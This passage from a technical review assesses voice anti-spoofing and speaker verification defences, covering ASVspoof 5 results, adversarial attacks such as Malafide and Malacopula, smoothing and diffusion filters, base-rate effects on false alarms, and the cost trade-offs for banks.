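where $P_{\text{reject}}$ is the share of rightful users the system rejects, and the other two terms are the shares of ordinary impostors and spoofed recordings it accepts. A system that accepts everybody has a cost of 1. One that rejects 4% of rightful users and accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and 10% of spoofed recordings has a cost of 0.15.

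The assumptions put most of the weight on honest users and spoofing attacks, so a system can score well even if it is mediocre at telling ordinary speakers apart. The challenge ranked systems using each system's score at its best threshold, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges, held since 2015, in which teams submit detectors for the organisers to score. Earlier editions used studio-quality speech by about 100 people, while the fifth used audiobook recordings by almost 2,000 people, each with their own microphone and room. The main evaluation set had 138,688 live recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones from 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training or development data.

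The organisers also made the attacks harder to defend against by letting the contributors who built the cloning systems test their output on stand-in detectors and a stand-in verifier, then tune the systems accordingly. The clones were therefore designed to deceive a detector as well as a verifier.

Teams could enter under closed rules, which limited them to the challenge's training data, or open rules, which allowed outside data and pretrained models. The table lists the EERs reported for stand-alone detectors in Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper.

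| Detector | Rules | EER |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, baseline | closed | 36.04% |
| AASIST, baseline | closed | 29.12% |
| Best entry described as a single model | closed | 23.63% |
| Best entry, three models combined | closed | 8.61% |
| Best entry without a pretrained model | open | 9.18% |
| Best entry described as a single model | open | 5.56% |
| Best entry, six models combined | open | 2.59% |

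Pretrained models made the largest difference. The best single-model entry under the open rules had a lower EER than every combination of models under the closed rules. Without pretrained models, the open rules brought little benefit. The best open entry whose team said it used no pretrained model had an EER of 9.18%, slightly worse than the best closed entry.

A separate track tested the detector and verifier together. The last column below shows the error rate each cost would correspond to if all three kinds of error were equally frequent, though their actual frequencies may differ.

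| System | Rules | a-DCF | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | – | 0.6869 | 27% |
| Verifier fused with AASIST | closed | 0.6806 | 26% |
| One network for both tasks | closed | 0.5741 | 22% |
| Best entry | closed | 0.2814 | 11% |
| Best entry | open | 0.0756 | 3% |

Fusing the verifier with the spoofing detector AASIST barely helped, because AASIST was too weak to contribute much. The best open entry combined 12 detectors with a single verifier. Other leading teams also used more detectors than verifiers, which suggests they expected to gain more from better spoofing detection than from better speaker recognition.

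### New generators, codecs and recording conditions

AASIST's results show that success on one dataset poorly predicts success on another. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports that AASIST had an EER of 0.71% on half of the evaluation data from the 2019 challenge. On ASVspoof 5, the same design had an EER of 29.12%. RawNet2's EER rose from 3.29% to 36.04%. The ASVspoof 5 organisers suggest that varied recordings and more advanced attacks raised the error rates, but both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

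*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results by attack, using a weighted error equal to 1.9 times the share of live recordings rejected plus the share of spoofed recordings accepted. If both shares are 10%, the weighted error is 0.29.

An older system was sometimes harder to detect than the newest cloning systems. Under the closed rules, the hardest attack was MaryTTS, an old system that joins short pieces of recorded human speech. The sound within each piece is real, which may be why detectors trained mainly on neural synthesis had trouble with it. The easiest attacks were two of the newer systems, which clone a voice from a short sample. Under the open rules, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks, and the hardest was a publicly available version of YourTTS, with a cost of 0.33, equivalent to an error rate of about 11%. The development set already contained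 speech from another version of YourTTS, so a new version of a familiar method can still be hard to detect.

Compression also hides the traces of synthesis. The organisers passed some live and spoofed recordings through codecs, and the neural codec Encodec caused the most errors. Under the closed rules, the best entry had a cost of 0.35 on this speech and the second-best 0.55, with error rates of about 12% and 19%. Under the open rules, the three best entries had costs below 0.2, and the median for the better half of entries was 0.26.

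Conventional codecs at telephone bandwidth were the next hardest. They discard everything above 4,000 hertz, including any traces a cloning system leaves there. A bank that verifies customers by phone should therefore expect more errors than one that receives full-bandwidth audio through an app. The track for combined systems left out Encodec, MP3 and M4A, so its results don't cover the hardest kind of compression.

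Some commercial detectors now have much lower reported error rates. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that sells such a detector, cites a public leaderboard on which four competing products have EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. The paper calls these figures indicative because the leaderboard doesn't document which part of the data it used. The figures also aren't directly comparable with results from the 2024 challenge, whose entrants hadn't trained on the attacks they faced. The list of attacks is now public, and developers can produce training speech with many of the same systems. A low error rate on ASVspoof 5 is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2024 that a detector can handle unfamiliar cloning systems.

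Checking the results independently is not easy either. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that some attack methods in ASVspoof 5 are only partly disclosed, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that the labels and origin of crowdsourced recordings are in doubt.

### The best detector at a preset threshold

The entry with the 2.59% EER also accepted all 542,086 spoofed recordings at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. They had set it at −0.64, the value that suits their assumed penalties for errors if scores are log-likelihood ratios. Such a score is positive if the recording is more likely assuming it is live than assuming it is spoofed, and negative if the reverse is true. This detector's scores ran from 0 to 1, so every recording was above the threshold.

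Many other leading entries made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues showed that it is easy to correct by converting each score $y$ to $\log\big(y/(1-y)\big)$. A score of 0.2 becomes −1.39 and falls below the threshold, while a score of 0.9 becomes 2.20 and stays above it. The conversion sharply reduced the costs at preset thresholds. The third-placed open entry, which had calibrated its scores before submission, had a cost of 0.0937 at the best threshold and 0.1375 at the preset one.

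Before using a detector, an operator has to calibrate it on live and spoofed speech similar to what the system will receive.

### Replayed speech

A replayed recording is the customer's real voice, so it has no traces of synthesis. A detector has to recognise the effects of the loudspeaker, the second microphone and the room. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) covered synthetic and converted speech as well as replay, which it simulated under controlled conditions. The 2021 edition also had a replay task, but ASVspoof 5 did not, so none of the error rates above apply to replay.

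A detector that works well against cloned voices may not work well against replayed ones, or the reverse. In the 2019 challenge, a detector based on SENet, a variant of ResNet, ranked third for replayed speech but only 14th for synthetic and converted speech. An operator who wants protection against both attacks should test detectors on both, and may need two of them.

Even a good replay detector has nothing to find if the attacker sends the stolen file directly into the call.

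### Smoothing and adversarial training for the detector

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* that FGSM and PGD perturbations can fool spoofing detectors, even when the attacker doesn't have the detector's weights. An attacker with a cloned voice therefore has a way past both checks, because the clone already passes the verifier and the perturbation only has to make the detector classify it as live.

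Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*, then tested two defences: smoothing filters and retraining on perturbed examples. They trained a SENet and a VGG-type network on synthetic and converted speech from ASVspoof 2019 and attacked both with ten steps of PGD. They tested the filters before and after retraining the networks. The table gives the share of recordings each detector classified correctly.

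| Test speech | SENet, ordinary | VGG, ordinary | SENet, adversarial training | VGG, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 99.97% | 99.99% | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| PGD | 48.32% | 37.06% | 92.40% | 98.60% |
| PGD, median filter | 82.00% | 92.72% | 93.74% | 98.96% |
| PGD, mean filter | 82.39% | 93.95% | 93.76% | 99.24% |
| PGD, Gaussian filter | 78.93% | 84.39% | 83.72% | 87.22% |

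Adversarial training worked better than any filter on its own, and it raised the SENet's error rate on unperturbed speech by only 0.22 percentage points. Adding a median or mean filter afterwards helped slightly. The Gaussian filter made the retrained networks worse, raising the VGG network's error rate from 1.4% to 12.8%.

Wu and colleagues didn't report how smoothing affects unperturbed speech, so the filter results leave out half of what an operator needs to know. The Gaussian filter's effect on the retrained networks suggests that it removes traces the detectors rely on. When Wu and colleagues later placed smoothing filters before verifiers, the filters seriously damaged clean speech.

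An operator should expect worse results than the experiment's, for three reasons. The test speech came from the same kinds of cloning systems as the training speech, and the near-perfect accuracy on unperturbed recordings reflects this. The attacker in the filter tests didn't know about the filter. Wu and colleagues also don't make clear whether they computed new perturbations for the retrained networks. If they reused the old ones, the 92.40% and 98.60% measure resistance to attacks designed for different weights, which is much easier to achieve.

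The attack also changed the spectrogram rather than the audio, and Panariello and colleagues point out that such attacks become much weaker once the attacker converts the altered features back into sound. The experiment therefore shows that the two defences can help, but not how well they work against a recording that an attacker could submit.

### A self-supervised front end against transferred attacks

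In a follow-up, *Defense for Black-box Attacks on Anti-spoofing Models by Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Liu and Lee (2020) replaced the spectrogram at the detector's input with the internal values of Mockingjay, the masked-reconstruction model that preceded TERA. They pretrained a 12-layer version on 360 hours of LibriSpeech, then trained two convolutional detectors, a SENet and an LCNN, on its output. The attacker computed perturbations on an ordinary LCNN without Mockingjay to attack the SENet systems, and on an ordinary SENet to attack the LCNN systems.

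The detectors with Mockingjay withstood FGSM and PGD at every strength tested, while those with median, mean or Gaussian smoothing failed as the perturbations grew. Wu and colleagues also tested a Mockingjay with random weights, to check whether the attack had failed only because the attacker's network had a different structure. It gave some protection to the LCNN against weak attacks but none to the SENet, so the pretraining must have contributed most of the protection.

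They also measured how far the perturbation travelled through the model. If $h_i$ is the output of layer $i$ for an original recording and $\hat{h}_i$ the output for its perturbed version, the noise-to-signal ratio of that layer is

$$\frac{\|\hat{h}_i-h_i\|_2}{\|h_i\|_2},$$

which they added up over all pairs of recordings. A ratio that falls from 0.20 at the input to 0.05 at the last layer would mean that the model had removed three quarters of the relative disturbance. In the pretrained model the ratio kept falling from layer to layer. With random weights it soon stopped falling.

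All these attackers were unaware of Mockingjay, so the experiment supports this defence only against transferred attacks.

### Malafide and Malacopula

ASVspoof 5 was the first edition to include attacks that manipulate the detector or the verifier directly. Seven of its 16 evaluation attacks used Malafide, Malacopula or both. Each of these attacks applies one fixed distortion to all recordings of a certain kind, like an equaliser setting, rather than adding a separate perturbation to each recording. The attacker can therefore prepare the distortion in advance and use it during a live call.

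Malafide targets the spoofing detector by weakening the traces that a particular cloning system leaves. Panariello and colleagues tested it on three detectors with synthetic and converted speech from ASVspoof 2019. The table gives the highest EER they found for each detector.

| Detector | No attack | Attack computed on this detector | Attack computed on another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 21.95% | 23.93% |
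| AASIST | 0.71% | 13.87% | 2.35% |
| With wav2vec 2.0 | 1.01% | 12.30% | 3.63% |

The self-supervised detector was the most robust to an attacker who had its weights, but its equal error rate still rose twelvefold. Pretraining offered only partial protection in this test, which gave the attacker full access, unlike the Mockingjay experiment.

Adding a verifier made a large difference. Panariello and colleagues fused each detector with a verifier and measured an EER that counted both ordinary impostors and spoofed recordings as impostors. Malafide raised this EER from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with the self-supervised detector. The same attack had raised the self-supervised detector's EER to 6.81% when it was used alone. They think fooling the stronger detector takes so much distortion that the clone no longer sounds enough like the victim. The best argument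 for combining the two scores is that changes that hide a clone from the detector can also make it match the victim's voice less closely.

The Malacopula attack makes a cloned voice more convincing to the verifier, and the attacker prepares it for one victim and one cloning system. In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) found that it increased the errors of all three verifiers they tested, including one not used to prepare the attack. But it also made most of the clones easier for AASIST to detect and reduced their estimated sound quality from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2.

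Todisco and colleagues warned that this result came from clean studio recordings and that the distortion resembles background noise. Results from ASVspoof 5, which used varied microphones and rooms, partly confirmed the warning. Under the closed rules, Malafide substantially increased errors for most of the better detectors, and Malacopula increased them less. The top-ranked detector instead did better against two of the attacks that included Malacopula. For combined systems under the closed rules, Malacopula raised the typical a-DCF by more than 0.1, which is as harmful as accepting about 12% more of the spoofed recordings.

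Under the open rules, the gap between these attacks and ordinary clones was much smaller, so the pretrained models again helped most. But every team faced the same recordings, and nobody had computed the distortions for the teams' own detectors, so the results measure how well the attacks transfer to unfamiliar systems. Panariello and colleagues' experiment suggests that an attacker with a copy of the detector could do more damage.

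Many of the teams had also trained with RawBoost, a tool that adds varied distortions to training speech. Todisco and colleagues note that RawBoost uses the same mathematical model of distortion as Malacopula. It may have prepared the detectors for the attack much as adversarial training would, but with random distortions instead of computed ones. The challenge results don't isolate its effect, and the winning open detector was trained without it.

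Since the challenge, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* has reported detecting 15 of the 16 ASVspoof 5 attacks at least 99.9% of the time, including those that use Malafide and Malacopula. The exception appears to be YourTTS, which was also the hardest attack under the open rules. The vendor took these measurements itself on the same fixed recordings, so they don't show what would happen if someone prepared Malafide or Malacopula against this detector.

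*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2025 attack that got past combined systems 82% of the time without access to their weights. Lossy compression weakens the attack, so a codec might serve as a filter. But compression also hides the traces of ordinary clones, as the Encodec results show, so an operator would have to check that the codec doesn't let in more clones than it stops.

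### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in July 2025. The authentication volume covers people who use government information systems over a network, so it is written for public services rather than banks.

The revision introduced requirements for detecting biometric injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds a prepared file into the system instead of presenting a voice or face to the sensor. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has since added criteria based on the revision.

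An app might detect injected audio by checking that the sound really comes from the phone's microphone. This check doesn't need to recognize a clone, so it would work however natural the voice sounds. It would also stop many of the perturbed files in earlier experiments, which went straight into the verifier. It wouldn't stop an impostor who plays a clone to a real microphone, and it is harder to apply to an ordinary phone call, where the bank has no software on the caller's device.

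## What do the defences cost honest users?

A filter alters every call a bank receives, even if hardly any of those calls are attacks. A small rise in errors on clean speech can therefore outweigh a large fall in errors under attack. With simple smoothing, the rise outweighed the fall once there were about two clean recordings for every attacked one. With the learned-noise filter PnP-Diff, that ratio would probably have to exceed 100. Detectors don't change the audio, but when attacks are rare, nearly all their alarms are false.

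### Mixing clean and attacked calls

In their study of self-supervised filters, Wu and colleagues defined pooled error rates to measure a defence on a mixture of clean and attacked trials. The pooled false rejection rate is the share of all target trials that the verifier rejects, and the pooled false acceptance rate is the share of all non-target trials that it accepts. The threshold stays where the two error rates on clean trials are equal, so the error rate on the clean part of the mixture is the clean equal error rate (EER).

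If $A$ is the error rate on attacked trials, $C$ the error rate on clean ones and $r$ the number of clean trials for every attacked one, then

$$\text{pooled error rate} = \frac{A + r\,C}{1+r}.$$

The table applies this formula to false rejections by the r-vector system under the BIM attack. For the equal mixture, the formula's results are within 0.1 points of Wu and colleagues' measurements.

| Filter | 1 clean trial per attack | 10 per attack | 100 per attack |
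|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| Mean filter | 28.3% | 27.7% | 27.6% |
| Nine self-supervised filters | 18.7% | 15.3% | 14.7% |

Both filters help when half the trials are attacks. With 100 clean trials per attack, the verifier makes the fewest mistakes without a filter, and the mean filter makes it reject almost three times as many honest users.

### The break-even ratio

A filter stops paying for itself where the pooled error rates with and without it are equal. With the subscript 0 for the undefended system and 1 for the filtered one, this happens when $A_0 + rC_0 = A_1 + rC_1$, which gives

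$$r = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{C_1 - C_0}.$$

The break-even ratio is the fall in errors under attack divided by the rise in errors on clean speech. For false rejections on the r-vector system, the ratio is about 1.9 for the mean filter, matching the earlier figure. For the nine self-supervised filters, it is (64.29 − 22.72) / (14.59 − 8.87), or about 7.3, which is close to the crossover at about 8 in Wu and colleagues' plots.

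Training the verifier further on filtered speech reduces the clean EER, which raises the break-even ratio of clean trials to attacks. If the protection stays the same, as Wu and colleagues report, the nine filters break even at about 13 clean trials per attack on the r-vector system and 32 on the x-vector system. A service where one call in 1,000 is an attack receives 999 clean calls per attack, far more than either figure.

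The same calculation for the 2026 filters uses the EERs that Bai and colleagues measured on an ECAPA-TDNN verifier under 50 steps of MI-FGSM.

| Filter | Fall in EER under attack (points) | Rise in clean EER (points) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PnP-Diff, one step | 64.90 | 0.50 | 130 |
| Descript Audio Codec | 50.50 | 0.45 | 112 |
| DAP | 41.20 | 0.40 | 103 |
| Plain noise, 0.005 | 64.60 | 0.95 | 68 |
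| AudioPure | 65.50 | 1.65 | 40 |
| Plain noise, 0.01 | 65.55 | 1.70 | 39 |
| AcademiCodec | 60.70 | 4.10 | 15 |

These ratios are only a rough guide. The EER on attacked trials uses a threshold adjusted to suit the attack, whereas an operator keeps the threshold fixed. The rise in clean errors is also too small to measure precisely. For PnP-Diff it is ten extra mistakes in 2,000 trials of each kind, and the ratio would be 87 with five more mistakes or 260 with five fewer.

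The ratio only compares a filter with having no filter, so a high ratio doesn't make a filter the best choice. DAP reaches a ratio of 103 because it hardly affects clean speech, even though it leaves more than a quarter of decisions wrong under attack.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The break-even ratio weights all mistakes equally, but an operator may consider some worse than others. *Optimizing Tandem Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2022) uses the false rejection rate as a proxy for convenience and the false acceptance rate as a proxy for security.

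Suppose a false acceptance costs $k$ times as much as a false rejection, and all attackers are impostors trying to get in. Leaving ordinary impostors aside, a filter is worthwhile if

$$k \times \text{fall in false acceptances under attack} \;>\; r \times \text{rise in clean false rejections}.$$

If one call in 10,000 is an attack, $r$ is almost 10,000. For a defence to be worthwhile on the r-vector system, $k$ then has to be more than about 4,400 for the mean filter and 1,100 for the nine self-supervised filters. On the ECAPA-TDNN, using EERs in place of the two error rates, $k$ has to be more than about 260 for plain noise of 0.01 and 77 for PnP-Diff. If turning away a customer costs a bank \$2 in staff time, PnP-Diff saves money once a successful impostor costs the bank more than about \$154, a threshold many banks would accept.

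If the attacker knows the filter, the required $k$ rises only to about 86 for PnP-Diff but to more than 600 for plain noise, based on the adaptive results. The PnP-Diff figure may be too low, because a more careful adaptive attack might do more damage.

The cost measure in the ASVspoof 5 challenge shows how much the assumed frequency of attacks matters. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) gives the formula for the weight on rejected live speech:

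$$\beta = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{fa}}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of rejecting live speech, $C_{\text{fa}}$ the cost of accepting a spoofed recording and $\pi$ the assumed share of attacks. The organisers set the costs to 1 and 10 and the share to 5%, which gives the weight of 1.9 mentioned earlier. At one attack in 10,000, the weight would be about 1,000. A detector that caught every attack but refused 1% of live callers would then have a cost of 10, compared with 1 for accepting everybody.

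*Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) calls the assumed share of attacks subjective because the actual share is unknown. The share may also depend on the defence, since attackers will probably target a system more often if they know it is weak. An operator can repeat the calculation for several plausible shares and see whether the decision changes.

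### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

If $p$ is the share of calls that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

The best score-shift detector in Bai and colleagues' 2026 test caught 96.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows what those rates would mean for a million calls.

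| Frequency of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 of 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 966 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 8.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,660 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 49.4% |

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates the effect for software that detects intrusions on computer networks, using the example of a site with a million log entries and two intrusions a day. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of the alarms would still be real, so the false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate.

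If one call in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack but also flags 1% of honest calls would be right in only about 1% of its alarms. A stricter threshold raises that share far more than catching more attacks does. The vocoder-based detector from 2021 caught 97.30% of medium-strength attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 88.60% at 0.1%. In a million calls, 100 of them attacks, the stricter setting would miss about nine more attacks but avoid 49,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 0.2% to 8%. *MDD*'s detector caught 98.0% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate and 96.9% at 5%, so in the same million calls the looser setting would catch about one more attack and raise 50,000 more false alarms.

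For half the alarms to be real at this frequency, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. At that rate, an operator would need about 100,000 clean recordings to see even ten false alarms, many more than the experiments used to set their thresholds.

### What to do with a flagged call

The simplest response when the detector flags a recording is to refuse the call. Wu and colleagues' pooled results for their 2021 detector assume this response and are based on an equal mix of clean and attacked trials. The false acceptances include attacked recordings of rightful users, which the system should also refuse.

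| Verifier and attack | False acceptances, verifier alone | With detector | False rejections, verifier alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector, BIM | 39.08% | 10.01% | 8.87% | 24.24% |
| r-vector, FGSM | 37.19% | 12.68% | 8.87% | 30.95% |
| r-vector, JSMA | 39.60% | 8.91% | 8.87% | 18.18% |
| x-vector, BIM | 31.21% | 9.17% | 6.71% | 11.26% |
| x-vector, FGSM | 30.36% | 10.53% | 6.71% | 13.42% |
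| x-vector, JSMA | 31.27% | 10.01% | 6.71% | 12.12% |

The detector cut false acceptances by about two thirds or more in all six cases, but it also rejected many more honest users. These false rejections come from clean recordings alone, so at the same detection threshold their rate would not fall if attacks stopped. On the r-vector system under FGSM, nearly a third of honest users would be rejected.

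Recent detectors can do much better. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate adds at most one percentage point to the false rejection rate. But if one call in 10,000 is an attack and the system refuses every flagged call, the detector is justified only if accepting an impostor is more than about 100 times as harmful as rejecting a customer.

Asking the caller to speak again inconveniences honest callers less. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one honest caller in 10,000 would trigger two alarms in a row if the alarms were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because a poor microphone or an unusual voice may cause a large score shift every time. An average rate of 1% could mean that a tenth of customers face an alarm on a tenth of their calls.

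A second attempt also helps the attacker. If the system accepts anyone whose second recording passes, an attack with a 3.4% chance of escaping detection gets through about 6.7% of the time, again assuming independent attempts. With five attempts, it gets through about 16% of the time. The operator therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

The third option is another check, such as a PIN or a code sent to the customer's phone. With one attack in 10,000 calls, the detector would trigger about 105 extra checks for every attack it caught. If a check costs \$1, that is \$105 per attack caught. Honest customers lose some time but still get through, so the false alarm rate can be higher than in a system that refuses flagged calls, provided the other check is hard to defeat.

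*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes a graded response instead, using waiting-time policies. A bank could apply a similar idea to speaker verification by letting a flagged caller hear a balance but asking for a code before any transfer.

Staff who review alarms may also stop trusting them. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, mills and ships which suggest that most operators lose trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. If one call in 10,000 were an attack, 99% of the voice detector's alarms would be false, so an automatic extra check is probably safer than relying on staff to judge each alarm.

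NIST's 2025 guidelines forbid voice comparison in the government services they cover, but their rules for other biometrics are still a useful model. They require a non-biometric alternative for every user and allow biometrics only together with a physical device. After five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if the system has adequate checks for fake samples, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new try. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with those checks, the system must disable biometric login and offer another method if the user has one.

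The guidelines also set a false acceptance limit of one in 10,000 for ordinary impostors and recommend a false rejection rate below 5%. Studies of filters mostly report the EER. At the EER threshold, a verifier with PnP-Diff accepts 1.75% of ordinary impostors, 175 times the limit. A stricter threshold would reject more rightful users, and Bai and colleagues' EERs don't show how many extra rejections the filter would cause there.

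### Processing time and sound quality

Bai and colleagues timed the filters on a powerful graphics processor. The real-time factor is the time the filter and verifier take to process a recording, divided by the recording's length. They also measured speech quality with PESQ, where higher scores are better, and the share of words that the speech recogniser Whisper got wrong. The clean recordings are audiobook speech from LibriSpeech, and the attacked ones are VoxCeleb clips perturbed by 50 steps of MI-FGSM.

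| Filter | Real-time factor | PESQ, clean | Word errors, clean | PESQ, attacked | Word errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.88% | 3.78 | 4.69% |
| Plain noise, 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.29 | 3.20% | 1.44 | 8.49% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 0.014 | 1.43 | 3.14% | 1.61 | 6.15% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 0.014 | 1.04 | 6.58% | 1.06 | 23.69% |
| PnP-Diff, then its own denoiser | 0.017 | 3.27 | 4.83% | 3.59 | 5.80% |
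| SpeechTokenizer | 0.018 | 2.59 | 3.10% | 1.99 | 10.06% |
| AudioPure | 0.050 | 1.30 | 3.20% | 1.44 | 8.64% |

No caller would notice the difference in speed between most of these filters. For three seconds of speech, the whole process takes 18 milliseconds with plain noise, 42 with PnP-Diff and 150 with AudioPure. But the version of AudioPure that chooses the number of noise steps for each recording has a real-time factor of 1.085, so the caller would wait more than three seconds.

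Speed matters more to the operator's budget. If one such processor handled recordings one after another at the measured rate, it could process about 167 hours of speech in an hour with plain noise, 71 with PnP-Diff and 20 with AudioPure. Adding more noise widens the gap between PnP-Diff and AudioPure. AudioPure runs its denoiser again for each added step, so its real-time factor rises to 0.132 with three steps, while PnP-Diff adds all the noise at once and stays at 0.014. All the filters would probably take longer on a phone or an ordinary server.

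Most of the filters make speech sound much worse. Plain noise, AudioPure and PnP-Diff all score below 1.5 on clean speech. PnP-Diff's own denoiser raises the score to 3.27, but also raises the verifier's clean EER from 1.75% to 2.35%.

Poor sound doesn't always make words harder to recognise. On clean audiobook speech, Whisper made slightly fewer errors with plain noise or PnP-Diff than with no filter. Noise has no obvious reason to help, so it is safer to conclude only that it did not make clear, carefully read speech harder to recognise. The denoiser gave much better sound but more word errors.

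The VoxCeleb results are probably a better guide to telephone calls, because the recordings are noisier and the speech is less careful. These clips have no transcripts, so Bai and colleagues compared Whisper's transcript of each clip with its transcript of the clean version. Plain noise raised the share of differing words from 4.69% to 8.49%, while PnP-Diff raised it only to 6.15% and PnP-Gaussian raised it to nearly a quarter.

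Sound quality matters only if the filtered audio also goes to a call-centre agent or to software that transcribes the caller's instructions. Most operators can avoid this by filtering a separate copy for the verifier. A bank that keeps recordings for disputes should store the unfiltered audio, because filtering may hide the perturbation that investigators would need to identify an attack.

### Training and replacing the verifier

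Adding plain noise needs no training, and AudioPure's developers have published a trained model. The Mask Diffusion Detector was trained for only 10,000 updates, with four recordings each. *MDD* calls the method lightweight but gives no processing times, and the detector also has to run three other pretrained models on each recording.

PnP-Diff needs only one set of attacked recordings, and its results on unfamiliar verifiers suggest that an operator could replace the verifier and keep the filter. Adversarial training takes far more work. Bai and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat it for each verifier, and *MDD* adds that they have to keep retraining the verifier as new attacks appear.

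Filtering usually lowers a rightful user's score a little, so a system that keeps its old acceptance threshold may reject more customers than the clean EER suggests. The operator should reset the threshold on filtered clean speech when installing a filter or changing the verifier, even if the filter needs no retraining. A score-shift detector has a second threshold that needs the same calibration.
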